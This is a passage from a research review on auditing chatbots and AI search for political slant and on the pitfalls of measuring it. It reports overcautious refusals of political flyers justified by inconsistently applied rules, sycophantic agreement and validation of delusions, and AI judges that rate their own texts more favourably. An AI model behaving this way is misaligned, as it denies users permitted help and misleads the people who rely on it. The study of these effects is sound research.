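Google's decisions about when to show overviews can also change over time. In the seven countries that already had overviews in 2024, they appeared for 1% of queries about Covid that autumn, compared with 51% of other health queries. A year later, they appeared for 66% of the Covid queries. Aral and colleagues link the increase to President Trump's January 2025 order against government pressure on platforms to remove misinformation. The timing is consistent with this, but measurements so far apart cannot show when or why Google made the change. The comparison of countries covered only how often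 overviews appeared, so it cannot show whether their content varied by country.

### Putting a country in the prompt

An app may also pass the user's country to the model as text, even when it is irrelevant to the question. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) paired each of 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", with 193 countries. They put the country in a short user profile above the request, in the system prompt, or in both, and counted how often the answer mentioned the country.

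The five models almost never mentioned a country when the prompt didn't include one. When it did, the rate of mentions ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the country only in the system prompt, to 31.7% for the small model Llama 3.1-8B, with the country in both the system and user prompts. For example, the Chinese model Qwen3-8B wrote that "time is a tide in Kiribati" when the prompt said the user was there. The system prompt also instructed the models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged such references.

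Lipphardt and colleagues added the user's location to prompts for one model, Qwen 2.5, and found no significant change in how often it moderated its replies. A stated location can apparently change the wording of an answer without affecting whether the model is willing to give one. Neither experiment tested whether location changes the side a model takes on a political question, which would be a much larger change than mentioning a country.

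Even an empty profile had some effect. When Col and Chan replaced the country with the word "Unknown", Llama's rate rose from 0.04% to between 0.5% and 2.9%, partly because the model treated the word as a place name, writing phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown".

### The country a language suggests

When the user names no country, a model may guess one from the language. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", in English and Mandarin Chinese, without naming a country. A bilingual reader recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers described.

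When the system prompt asked for a single answer, the models described American rules in 74.5% of their answers to prompts in English and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their answers to prompts in Chinese. All seven models showed this pattern. The language of the prompt mattered far more than the developer's home country. Chinese companies' models described American rules in 81.1% of their answers to English prompts, compared with 69.6% for American companies' models.

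Without a system prompt, the models were less likely to assume one country's rules in English than in Chinese. American models assumed US rules in 29% of their English answers and otherwise mostly compared several countries or spoke in general terms. In Chinese, American models assumed China's rules in 43% of answers and Chinese models in 62%.

A difference between answers in two languages can look political when the model is answering a different question in each. Someone in Canada who asks in Chinese about protections for free speech may get an answer about the law in China. If an auditor compared the political slant of that answer with that of the English one, the gap would partly reflect the two countries' laws. Naming the country in the prompt would remove much of this confusion, but it would also make the question less like one that people often ask.

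Wang and Suresh do not claim to have isolated the effect of language. A single researcher wrote both versions of the prompts, and the companies may have added hidden instructions about location to the models tested through their APIs.

### The country a question is about

The last kind of location can matter even when the user and the language stay the same. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sent all its requests from an Australian network address and asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about the governments or leaders of ten countries.

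According to the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, the five restrictive countries enforce laws that make it a crime to criticise the authorities, and Freedom House rates them "not free". The other five, the permissive countries, have no such laws or do not enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) reports that the rate for China was 45%.

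Some models justified their refusals with rules they applied inconsistently. They cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when the flyer was about Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince, but wrote it when the subject was Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not produce content that violated Thailand's laws on insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

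The network address cannot explain the gap, because it never changed. But the models may have inferred the user's location from the subject. Someone who wants a flyer against the Thai king could well be in Thailand, where handing it out might lead to prison. When the board asked whether people should protest against restrictive governments, models that advised against it often cited legal risk and personal safety rather than approval of the government. Stating in the prompt that the protest will take place in Brisbane would test this explanation. If the models still refused, concern for the user's safety could not be the reason.

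The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause of the gap, and it used only a small number of prompts. When the board asked for an opinion instead of a flyer or poem, however, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups of countries.

The effect of the subject can also depend on the provider. In the study by Lipphardt and colleagues, DeepSeek's online model moderated 47% of its replies to prompts about China, compared with 20% for the other companies' online models. That 27-point gap is far larger than any overall difference between network locations.

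### Stated political identity

A chatbot may have information about its user besides location. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They built the prompts from 573 questions, each in its basic form and in variations that added a line such as "I am a Democrat", "I am Hispanic" or "Explain your reasoning".

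The study measured the effect as the distance between embeddings of answers to different versions of the same question. Every model's answers changed with the user's stated identity. Among the models in this analysis, Google's Gemini models changed most, followed by Anthropic's Claude models and then OpenAI's GPT models. The effect was largest for questions about the candidates, events in the campaign and the significance of the election.

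The ranking of companies by sensitivity to identity is less certain than the finding that identity matters. When asked which candidate best fitted an adjective such as "trustworthy", GPT models refused most often and Gemini models least often, with Claude in between. The order for sensitivity was the reverse. A model that refuses everyone in similar words will look insensitive to identity, so part of the ranking may reflect how often each company's models refused.

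Some of the differences may also be noise. Even with the randomness set to zero and no access to the web, the models' answers varied from day to day, with Gemini 1.0 Pro's varying more than Claude 3 Haiku's. Chen and Koudas sent every request twice so that they could subtract this kind of variation, but the method that Cen and colleagues describe does not subtract it. Embedding distances cannot show whether an answer moved towards the user's politics or merely began by acknowledging them.

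Timoneda's experiment answers that last question for abortion, where GPT did shift its position towards the user's. The experiment also found that Claude was more willing to answer strongly conservative users. An audit whose scripted users had no identity would have missed this, and would have found little difference between Claude and Gemma.

### Memory and the clean account

Real users rarely announce a party affiliation, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. A consumer chatbot is more likely to pick up clues from earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory that a user is vegan can change a search for restaurants, and a memory that someone has often discussed church or trade union work could similarly change which news sources it finds. The experiments with stated identities make this plausible but do not measure it, because a single sentence next to the question is a much stronger signal than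 a detail saved months ago.

An audit that uses a clean scripted account misses any such effect. The form of the prompt may also differ from that of a real account. Col and Chan's test with "Unknown" suggests that the mere presence of a user profile can change what a model writes, so an account with no profile may behave differently from one whose profile contains nothing relevant to the question.

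A blank account does not represent the average user either. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model may infer who is asking when it has no information about the user, much as ChatGPT assumed the user was American when it had no location.

Auditors of search engines can give a scripted browser a history by having it visit chosen pages, as Damião and colleagues did. This is harder with a chatbot because two accounts that send the same messages will receive different replies, and the service may then save different memories from them. A difference between one "conservative" account and one "liberal" account could therefore be due to chance, and an auditor would need several accounts of each kind to tell.

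## Why generated answers cannot be compared item by item, and what is measured instead

Search audits compare web pages that exist independently of the audit. When Google and Mojeek return the same page, a program can match the two links, record their ranks and look up one credibility rating for both. This let Rönnback and colleagues show, without interpreting any of the pages, that sites associated with conspiracy theories supplied 3.8% of the rated results on Mojeek and under 0.1% on Google.

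Two chatbot answers have no separate items to match one by one. One may run to six paragraphs and the other to two sentences. A single sentence can combine information from three web pages, and nobody has rated either answer before the auditor reads it. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*. They argue that the usual standards for judging ranked lists do not directly apply to a single written answer.

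The same chatbot also rewords its answer on each run, which makes overlap measures useless. Search auditors can compare the difference between two engines with the difference between identical searches on one engine. But if two runs of the same chatbot share no sentences, their overlap is already zero, and another company's chatbot cannot score lower, whether it agrees with the first or contradicts it. Sometimes the substance changes too. When Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that call for "yes", "no" or "neither", up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes.

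Auditors therefore have to decide what counts as a difference between answers, and who or what will judge each answer. Either decision could change how important the provider looks relative to the wording of the query. If so, an audit's ranking of the two depends partly on how it scores the answers.

Auditors can deal with rewording by sending each prompt many times and comparing how often the answers have some property, without matching individual answers. If one chatbot takes a side in 40 of 50 answers and another in 10 of 50, the two clearly differ, even if no two of the 100 texts share a sentence. In IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue only if at least half of its answers, across 1,000 differently worded requests, took the same stance. GPT-4o mini met this standard on 180 of the 212 issues.

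The choice of which property to measure is harder to defend. Search auditors also make judgements, as when Kuznetsova and colleagues decided how to count pages that mentioned the biolabs story without debunking it, but they can always fall back on matching links. Chatbot auditors have to choose among several substitutes for link matching, and these can give conflicting results.

### Cited sources and similar texts

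The closest substitute for a list of search results is the list of sources an answer cites. Auditors can match these links and look up ratings for them, as they would for search results, but the lists are less stable. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, 18% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews appeared in both rounds, compared with 45% of the pages in Google's ordinary results.

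Many answers also cite nothing. GPT-4o, when it could choose whether to search, typically gave no links, while AI Overviews typically gave nine. AI Overviews often gave two links or fewer for short factual questions, and sometimes more than 30 for open-ended ones, such as which jobs AI will replace. Comparing sources therefore leaves out every answer that a model wrote from its training alone. It can also give some questions far more weight than others, unless the auditor first calculates a score for each answer. And a citation does not show whether the answer endorsed the source or rebutted it.

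A common way to compare the texts themselves is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical texts. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*. They took 500 real search queries in English, translated them into Chinese, and sent both versions to Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu from Milan. Baidu wrote an AI answer to only 20 of the English queries, so the study compares three combinations of search engine and language instead of four. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's counts.

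| Comparison | Median similarity of answers | Jaccard index of cited domains | Shared domains as a share of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Chinese and Google in English | 0.79 | 0.034 | 7% |
| Google in Chinese and Baidu in Chinese | 0.81 | 0.032 | 23% |
| Google in English and Baidu in Chinese | 0.70 | 0.008 | 6% |

The answers were fairly similar, but the sources barely overlapped. An auditor might therefore conclude that the provider and the language make little difference or an enormous one, depending on whether they looked only at the texts or only at the sources.

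The Jaccard index exaggerates the contrast, though. Baidu cited only 443 different domains in Chinese and Google cited 2,843, so the index could not have exceeded 0.16 even if Google had cited every one of Baidu's. The index also makes changing the provider and changing the language look equally important. Language looks more important if the number of shared domains is divided by the length of the shorter list instead, because Google in Chinese then has much more in common with Baidu in Chinese than with Google in English. Some of that language effect arises because Li and colleagues counted the Chinese and English editions of Wikipedia as separate domains.

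They also warn that the results do not show that any particular pair of similar answers relied on different sources, because they compared the texts question by question but pooled the sources across all questions. The program that made the embeddings read only the first 128 tokens of each answer, so it would have missed any differences after that. The queries were also everyday questions, such as what causes an inflamed pancreas, and answers on contested questions may differ more.

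A more basic weakness of similarity scores is that they don't show which side a text takes. An essay for same-sex marriage and an essay against it use much of the same vocabulary and may receive similar embeddings. The neutral-point method that Amayuelas and colleagues used captures the side by placing each text between a model's own arguments for and against.

### Refusals and evasions

Amayuelas and colleagues counted refusals by searching the opening of each text for phrases such as "I can't help" in 16 languages, then checking every match by hand, which left 790 refusals. This method finds stock messages but misses answers that politely change the subject.

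Human coders can look for evasion directly. FitzGerald and colleagues coded chatbots' answers about conspiracy theories for ten features and had two people independently code a tenth of the answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when coders agree perfectly. The coders agreed closely on whether an answer treated the theory and the official account as equals (0.95) and whether it countered the theory with facts (0.90). They agreed less on whether it avoided responding (0.79) or was non-committal (0.78), and least on whether it expressed disapproval of the user's question (0.65).

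Refusal rates capture an important choice by the provider, but not what a chatbot says when it answers. Refusals also affect the other measures, because an auditor can only score the stance of answers that exist. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) told models about a user's politics and then asked survey questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable replies to only 59% of these prompts, even after retries, and failed more often when the user was conservative. The researchers left Gemini out of that analysis. Averaging its usable replies would have compared it with other models on a different mix of users.

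### Stance

A stance label records which side an answer takes and how firmly. To check the five stance labels in IssueBench, two of the researchers labelled 500 texts and disagreed on 14. Their best AI classifier did less well, with an F1 score of 0.77 out of 1. This score is high only if the classifier finds most examples of each label and seldom applies a label wrongly. The classifier almost never confused the two sides. Most of its mistakes were over whether a text was entirely or mostly on one side, and merging those labels raised the score to 0.88.

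Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used stance labels to test a contrast very similar to "gay rights" versus "gay agenda". They asked ten models the same questions on ten topics, including LGBT+ rights, using the vocabulary of opposing camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms moved the average answer 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side that uses those terms.

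How often the terms made a model switch sides depended on the method. The seven models with publicly available weights switched in 24.0% of pairs when choosing from a list of options and in 9.8% when answering in their own words. The second figure is based on three AI judges, and using only one of them gives between 7.8% and 20.5%, depending on the judge. The average shift in stance hardly depended on the judge.

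To check the judges' ratings, members of the research team rated 200 of the free-text answers themselves. Their ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.85 and fell on the same side 80.5% of the time. But all 200 answers came from models with public weights. On answers from the commercial models (Claude, Gemini and GPT), any two judges chose the same broad category only 40% to 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% for the other models. Stance labels may therefore be least reliable for some of the products that are most important to compare in a provider audit.

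### Framing

Two answers can take the same side for different reasons. One might support same-sex marriage because the law should treat people equally, and the other because marriage makes families more stable. Framing codes record which aspects of an issue an answer emphasizes.

Researchers can use a general list of frames or write one for each issue. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses the 15 frames of the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of labelled news articles. The frames include morality, fairness and equality, public sentiment, and quality of life. An OpenAI model labelled 1,000 articles with an average of 3.7 frames each and scored each frame's prominence from 0 to 1. Because the list is the same for every issue, auditors can compare answers about abortion with answers about immigration.

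*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) instead builds its codes from a sample of the articles under study, on the grounds that frames depend too much on context to define in advance. A general list can be too coarse. For example, a coder might put both a defence of gay communities and an appeal to national tradition under "cultural identity". But auditors cannot compare results across issues or languages if each has its own codes.

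Some differences also escape readers who don't know the subject well. *Transphobia is in the eye of the prompter* examined how two language models answered real questions about trans identity from Quora. The models gave supportive answers even to some very hostile questions. When answers were hostile, the hostility was often subtle, and recognising it took deep knowledge of trans people's experience. General raters could all miss it, so high agreement between them would not reveal the problem.

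### Paired and slanted requests

Another approach is to give a chatbot opposing requests and compare its answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an argument for the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an argument for the Republicans'. An AI grader judges whether the model helped equally with both, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

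This gets around the comparability problem because each answer has a counterpart from the same model. Auditors can then compare the rate of equal treatment across companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as similar. It used system prompts for only some of the models, and says these prompts can noticeably affect the results.

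The test measures consistency and cannot detect every kind of slant. A model could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean towards one of them when asked a neutral question. It could also score well by writing two equally poor essays.

Whether acknowledging opposing views improves a chatbot's score depends on the auditor's values. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side most often, in 46% of its answers, which Anthropic treats as a sign of balance. FitzGerald and colleagues counted presenting both sides as equals among the harmful features of an answer. Each choice suits its subject, since tax policy has two respectable sides and the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya does not. But people disagree about which of these a question about trans rights resembles, so an auditor who scores balance on LGBTIQ+ issues is taking a position in that dispute. *Transphobia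 is in the eye of the prompter* objects to giving all sides on such questions because it can make prejudice look legitimate.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI instead varies how politically slanted its prompts are. It uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. One neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while a charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side better than the other, and refusing without good reason.

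OpenAI's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. An audit that used only two versions of each question could miss this pattern. OpenAI tested only its own models, so the results do not compare providers. It checked the grader against sample answers based on its own published standards, and even these did not score a perfect zero. The test leaves out web search, so it cannot detect slant in the choice of sources.

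OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, so it is a poor measure of how often people get a slanted answer to a contested question.

### Asking people

The most direct way to measure perceived slant is to show people the answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote each answer.

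Both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. They saw the second-most left-wing slant in xAI's models, yet xAI's Grok 4 came second for equal treatment in Anthropic's test a few months later. The models and prompts differed, but both results could be right, because a model can help both sides equally and still sound left-wing when someone asks for its own answer.

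Perceptions are a good measure of whether people find a chatbot fair, but not of whether it is accurate. Hall acknowledges that an answer can be factually correct and still seem biased. People also cannot easily notice what an answer on an unfamiliar subject leaves out. The ratings reflect what "left" and "right" meant to Americans in 2025, so the same answers might strike German or Polish readers differently.

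Hall says that surveys of this size are too expensive to repeat regularly, and that AI cannot yet predict people's perceptions accurately enough to replace the surveys. Most audits use AI graders anyway, because an audit produces far more answers than people could read.

### How automated graders create and hide differences

If an automated grader made the same mistakes on every company's answers, it would mostly make the differences between them harder to see. A grader that is more accurate on some companies' answers than on others' is a more serious problem. Suppose a grader detects slant in 90% of the slanted answers from a blunt chatbot but only 50% of those from a chatbot that hedges. If 30% of each chatbot's answers are slanted, the grader will report 27% for the first and 15% for the second, even though the two are equally slanted. If the true rates are 20% and 36%, it will report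 18% for both and hide a real difference.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, using 18 models and several prompts to produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are further right than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and small models about half the time. The most common error was missing a real difference. Others included finding a difference that did not exist and getting the direction of a real one wrong.

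The risk was about 5% for detecting humour but, with some models and prompts, over 65% for identifying ideology or frames, which an audit of contested questions relies on. Writing a better prompt for the grader made very little difference. Conclusions about large effects were more reliable, but results close to the threshold of statistical significance were wrong almost 70% of the time. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one between Llama 4 and its rivals, but they could easily change which of two factors with similar effects ranks first.

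Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among the models and prompts. They could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse 68% of the real differences. They recommend that researchers choose and publish their grading set-up before they see the results. They also found that 100 human labels alone, with an error rate of about 10%, protected better against false differences than a much larger set of AI labels. But a sample that small will often miss real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels about a fifth of the conclusions were wrong.

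Amayuelas and colleagues had three AI judges apply Anthropic's method for testing political balance to the same 2,419 pairs of texts. Google's Gemini rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed, so Gemini found about five times as many unbalanced pairs.

Most of the disagreement came from 258 pairs in which Gemini rated the model as more helpful with the case for a position and GPT rated it as equally helpful with both sides. The researchers checked 12 of these by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some, the model had listed the arguments against a position and then rebutted each one, which GPT apparently counted as help because the answer was substantial. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar problem with GPT-5, which sometimes accepted an answer that merely called the issue complex. The two graders'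 scores differed most for Llama 4, so a lenient grader can hide differences in how much providers' models evade.

The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own texts 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other judges did. It also seems to have applied the five-point refusal scale in reverse, since its scores tended to fall when the others' rose. The other two judges did not clearly favour their own texts.

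High agreement between graders can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% between people in a similar test. But two graders who each called a random 90% of pairs even-handed would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for chance agreement. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, Cohen's kappa for Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini was only 0.28.

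Some results were the same with all three judges. The same topics were rated most unbalanced, and models gave more help arguing for a position than against it. Comparisons across topics may therefore be more reliable than any single figure for how biased a chatbot is.

### One set of answers, three rankings

The choice of measure can determine whether the provider or the wording appears to matter more. In an invented example, an auditor sends two chatbots the neutral query "gay rights" and the negative query "gay agenda".

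| Chatbot and query | Answer | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| A, "gay rights" | Gay rights are legal protections, such as the right to marry. They have made many countries fairer. | An encyclopedia and a court |
| A, "gay agenda" | Critics use this phrase for campaigns to change marriage and discrimination law. Supporters call the changes equal treatment, and opponents call them special treatment. | An encyclopedia and a newspaper |
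| B, "gay rights" | Public acceptance of gay people has grown in many countries. This welcome change has let more of them live openly and raise families. | An encyclopedia and a polling company |
| B, "gay agenda" | Some people use this phrase because they dislike how public attitudes have changed. Others say the change lets gay people lead ordinary lives. | Two campaign sites with poor credibility ratings |

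The auditor scores each answer on stance, framing and sources. Stance towards gay rights runs from −2 for strong opposition to 2 for strong support. The framing score is how many of two frames, legality and fairness, the answer uses. Chatbot B uses neither frame and writes about public sentiment and quality of life. The source score is the number of the answer's sources that have low credibility ratings.

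| Chatbot and query | Stance | Legality and fairness frames | Low-credibility sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "gay rights" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A, "gay agenda" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, "gay rights" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, "gay agenda" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Share of variance: provider** | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| **Share of variance: wording** | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| **Share of variance: interaction** | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Stance depends only on the query's wording, as both chatbots support gay rights when the query is neutral and take no side when it is negative. Each chatbot writes about the same aspects whatever the query, so framing depends only on the provider. The provider and the wording affect sources equally. Chatbot B cites unreliable sites only in response to the negative query, much as Yandex returned disinformation-linked sites mainly for negative queries in the search audit.

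The auditor could average the three scores into a single measure of bias, but the result would depend on the weight given to each. It is also unclear which measure is best, because someone who reads only the text would care most about stance and framing, while someone who follows the links would care more about the sources.

With only four answers, a single label can also change the ranking within one measure. A grader might reasonably give A's answer on "gay agenda" a stance of 1 instead of 0, because it attributes the phrase to critics and mentions equal treatment. The four stance scores would then be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the wording's share of the variance would fall from 100% to 33%, level with the provider and the interaction. Occasional mistakes would matter much less in a real audit with many answers to each query, but a grader that always read A's style more generously than B's would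 still change the ranking, however many answers the auditor collected.

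## Whether tests through a developer interface describe the chatbot people use

Search audits load the same results page that the public sees. Most large chatbot comparisons instead send prompts through the developer interface (API), which normally leaves out the provider's hidden instructions, the user's saved memories and any filters specific to the app. The model searches the web only if the researcher switches search on.

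The layers that an app adds to the model, such as filters and instructions, are part of the provider's influence, so a comparison without them may underestimate that influence. A test of the model alone would have missed the filter that apparently blocked election prompts on Copilot in 2024. Leaving out these layers can also lead to an overestimate. If two companies' models lean in opposite directions but both companies instruct their apps to stay neutral on politics, an API test would find a large gap that the public hardly sees.

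The difference between developer interfaces and public chatbots may be one reason studies disagree. The EBU and Stanusch and colleagues tested the public products and found wide gaps between companies. Amayuelas and colleagues, who found that language mattered more than the model, used settings that consumer apps do not offer, such as zero randomness. But these studies also measured different things, so their results cannot show how much the interface matters. To measure that, researchers have to send the same prompts through both the developer interface and the public product.

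### Benchmarks sent both ways

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares results from the developer interface and the chatbot for two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. It uses nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six cover general abilities such as maths and common sense, and the other three cover social bias, sycophancy and the reliability of factual knowledge. None required the chatbots to discuss a contested social question.

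The researchers submitted each prompt to both interfaces within seconds of each other, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one interface. They repeated every prompt five times, each time in a new chat and a fresh browser. They turned off memory and tools. Gemini's app had no way to turn off web search, so they told it not to search.

On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, which is about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both run through the API. Repeated answers also varied more in the chat interface, where two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

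The average hides gaps in both directions, some of which reverse the order of two models from the same company.

| Benchmark and system | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Common sense (WinoGrande), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| Common sense (WinoGrande), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

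The largest gap was on sycophancy. The test uses posts by people who ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute, each paired with a version that reverses the moral roles. A chatbot that sides with the writer both times is probably just being agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28 points more often in the chat interface than through the API. This result is the closest to contested questions, because Forum AI reported a similar fault in ChatGPT, which agreed with opposite claims about voter ID laws.

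Wang and colleagues also ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once for each interface. Across the benchmarks, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was only 0.11 on a general knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, so small changes could reorder them. It was 0.96 on the factual reliability test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. API tests can therefore identify large differences between systems quite well, but they are unreliable for telling which of two similar systems does better in the app.

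### Whether system prompts explain the gap

If hidden instructions caused the gap between the interfaces, researchers could correct for it by copying those instructions into their API requests. Wang and colleagues tried this with five systems whose supposed system prompts were circulating publicly. Across 45 combinations of system and benchmark, the absolute gap in scores averaged 6.5 points without the system prompts and 6.4 with them. The prompts did, however, make the API's answers about as variable as those in the chat interface.

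The circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still be a cause. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to scores on the two benchmarks tested, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight tests. The remaining explanations include filters and the undisclosed routing of requests to different models. The companies may also run a different version of a model in the app from the one they offer developers under the same name. An auditor who only wants to measure the provider's influence can count these together, but cannot recreate them through the API.

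The researchers had switched off search and memory, two of the most important layers, so the 3.4-point gap also excludes their effects. On questions about current politics, the choice of sources could easily affect the answers more than any of the layers left on.

### Moderation of sensitive statements

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the 12-country study of moderation, compared the interfaces on material closer to contested questions in *Dual Standards* (2026). In October 2025, they sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both interfaces. The prompts covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as crime, and ranged from "How can I join the BLM movement?" to open expressions of hatred.

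Judges then decided which answer in each pair was more moderated. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which they chose one interface over the other.

| Judge | Gemini: chat interface | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: chat interface | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the researchers | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

All the judges found more moderation in the chat interface, but this doesn't firmly support Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the companies apply stricter policies there. The researchers sent each statement only once to each interface, so they couldn't measure how much answers from the same interface vary. Even if neither interface were stricter, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's widest, 18 pairs to 9, would occur by chance about one time in eight. Claude's splits are far too uneven to be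 chance, but Claude agreed with the human judges on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. The researchers also put their standard opening instruction in the system prompt for the API but in the message itself for the chat interface, which could have affected the answers.

A separate classifier, which rated each answer on its own, reversed the result for Gemini. It labelled 89% of the API answers and 78% of the chat interface answers as moderated. For ChatGPT, it labelled 26% of the API answers and 86% of the chat interface answers as moderated. For both chatbots, the interface with the longer answers had the higher rate, so the classifier may partly have been reacting to length.

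Answer length differed between the API and the chat interface much more clearly than moderation did. Gemini's answers were 34% longer through the API, while ChatGPT's were 98% longer in the chat interface. Length can affect audits that count frames or arguments, because a longer answer has room for more of them. An API test could make ChatGPT look less thorough than Gemini when the opposite is true in the apps.

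### Opposite gaps in two versions of ChatGPT

An audit of how ChatGPT handles delusional and conspiratorial thinking suggests that auditors can't correct for the chat interface's effect on answers, because that effect isn't always the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) started conversations from 14 opening messages, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and had another language model play the user for 20 turns. They ran every conversation with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the chat and developer interfaces, which made 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviours, including flattering the user, treating a delusion as true and raising the emotional stakes.

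ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface. It referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour in the chat interface than through the API, but the gap was smaller. OpenAI had presented the two API models as suitable for evaluating what people see on its website.

ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5 in the chat interface, and roughly six times as much or more through the API. The models ranked the same in both, but an audit that used only the API would have exaggerated how much OpenAI's newer model had improved.

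The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations for each model and interface. The simulated user also responded to what ChatGPT wrote, so a chance difference early on could grow over 20 turns. The graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, although using an AI grader instead did not change the main results.

### The case for the API

Researchers still have good reasons to use the API, and the first is scale. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 chat queries every three hours, or 1,200 a day. At that pace, collecting one model's answers to the 212,000 neutral prompts in IssueBench would take almost six months. Scale also matters because chatbot answers vary so much from run to run that an audit with few repetitions may not find any reliable difference.

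An API also lets researchers write the system prompt, set the randomness and add one layer at a time, which helps them find out why two answers differ. Chen and Koudas needed this control to vary a user's stated city separately from the network address. Companies sell API access for automated use, whereas a script that types into the consumer app may break the provider's terms of service.

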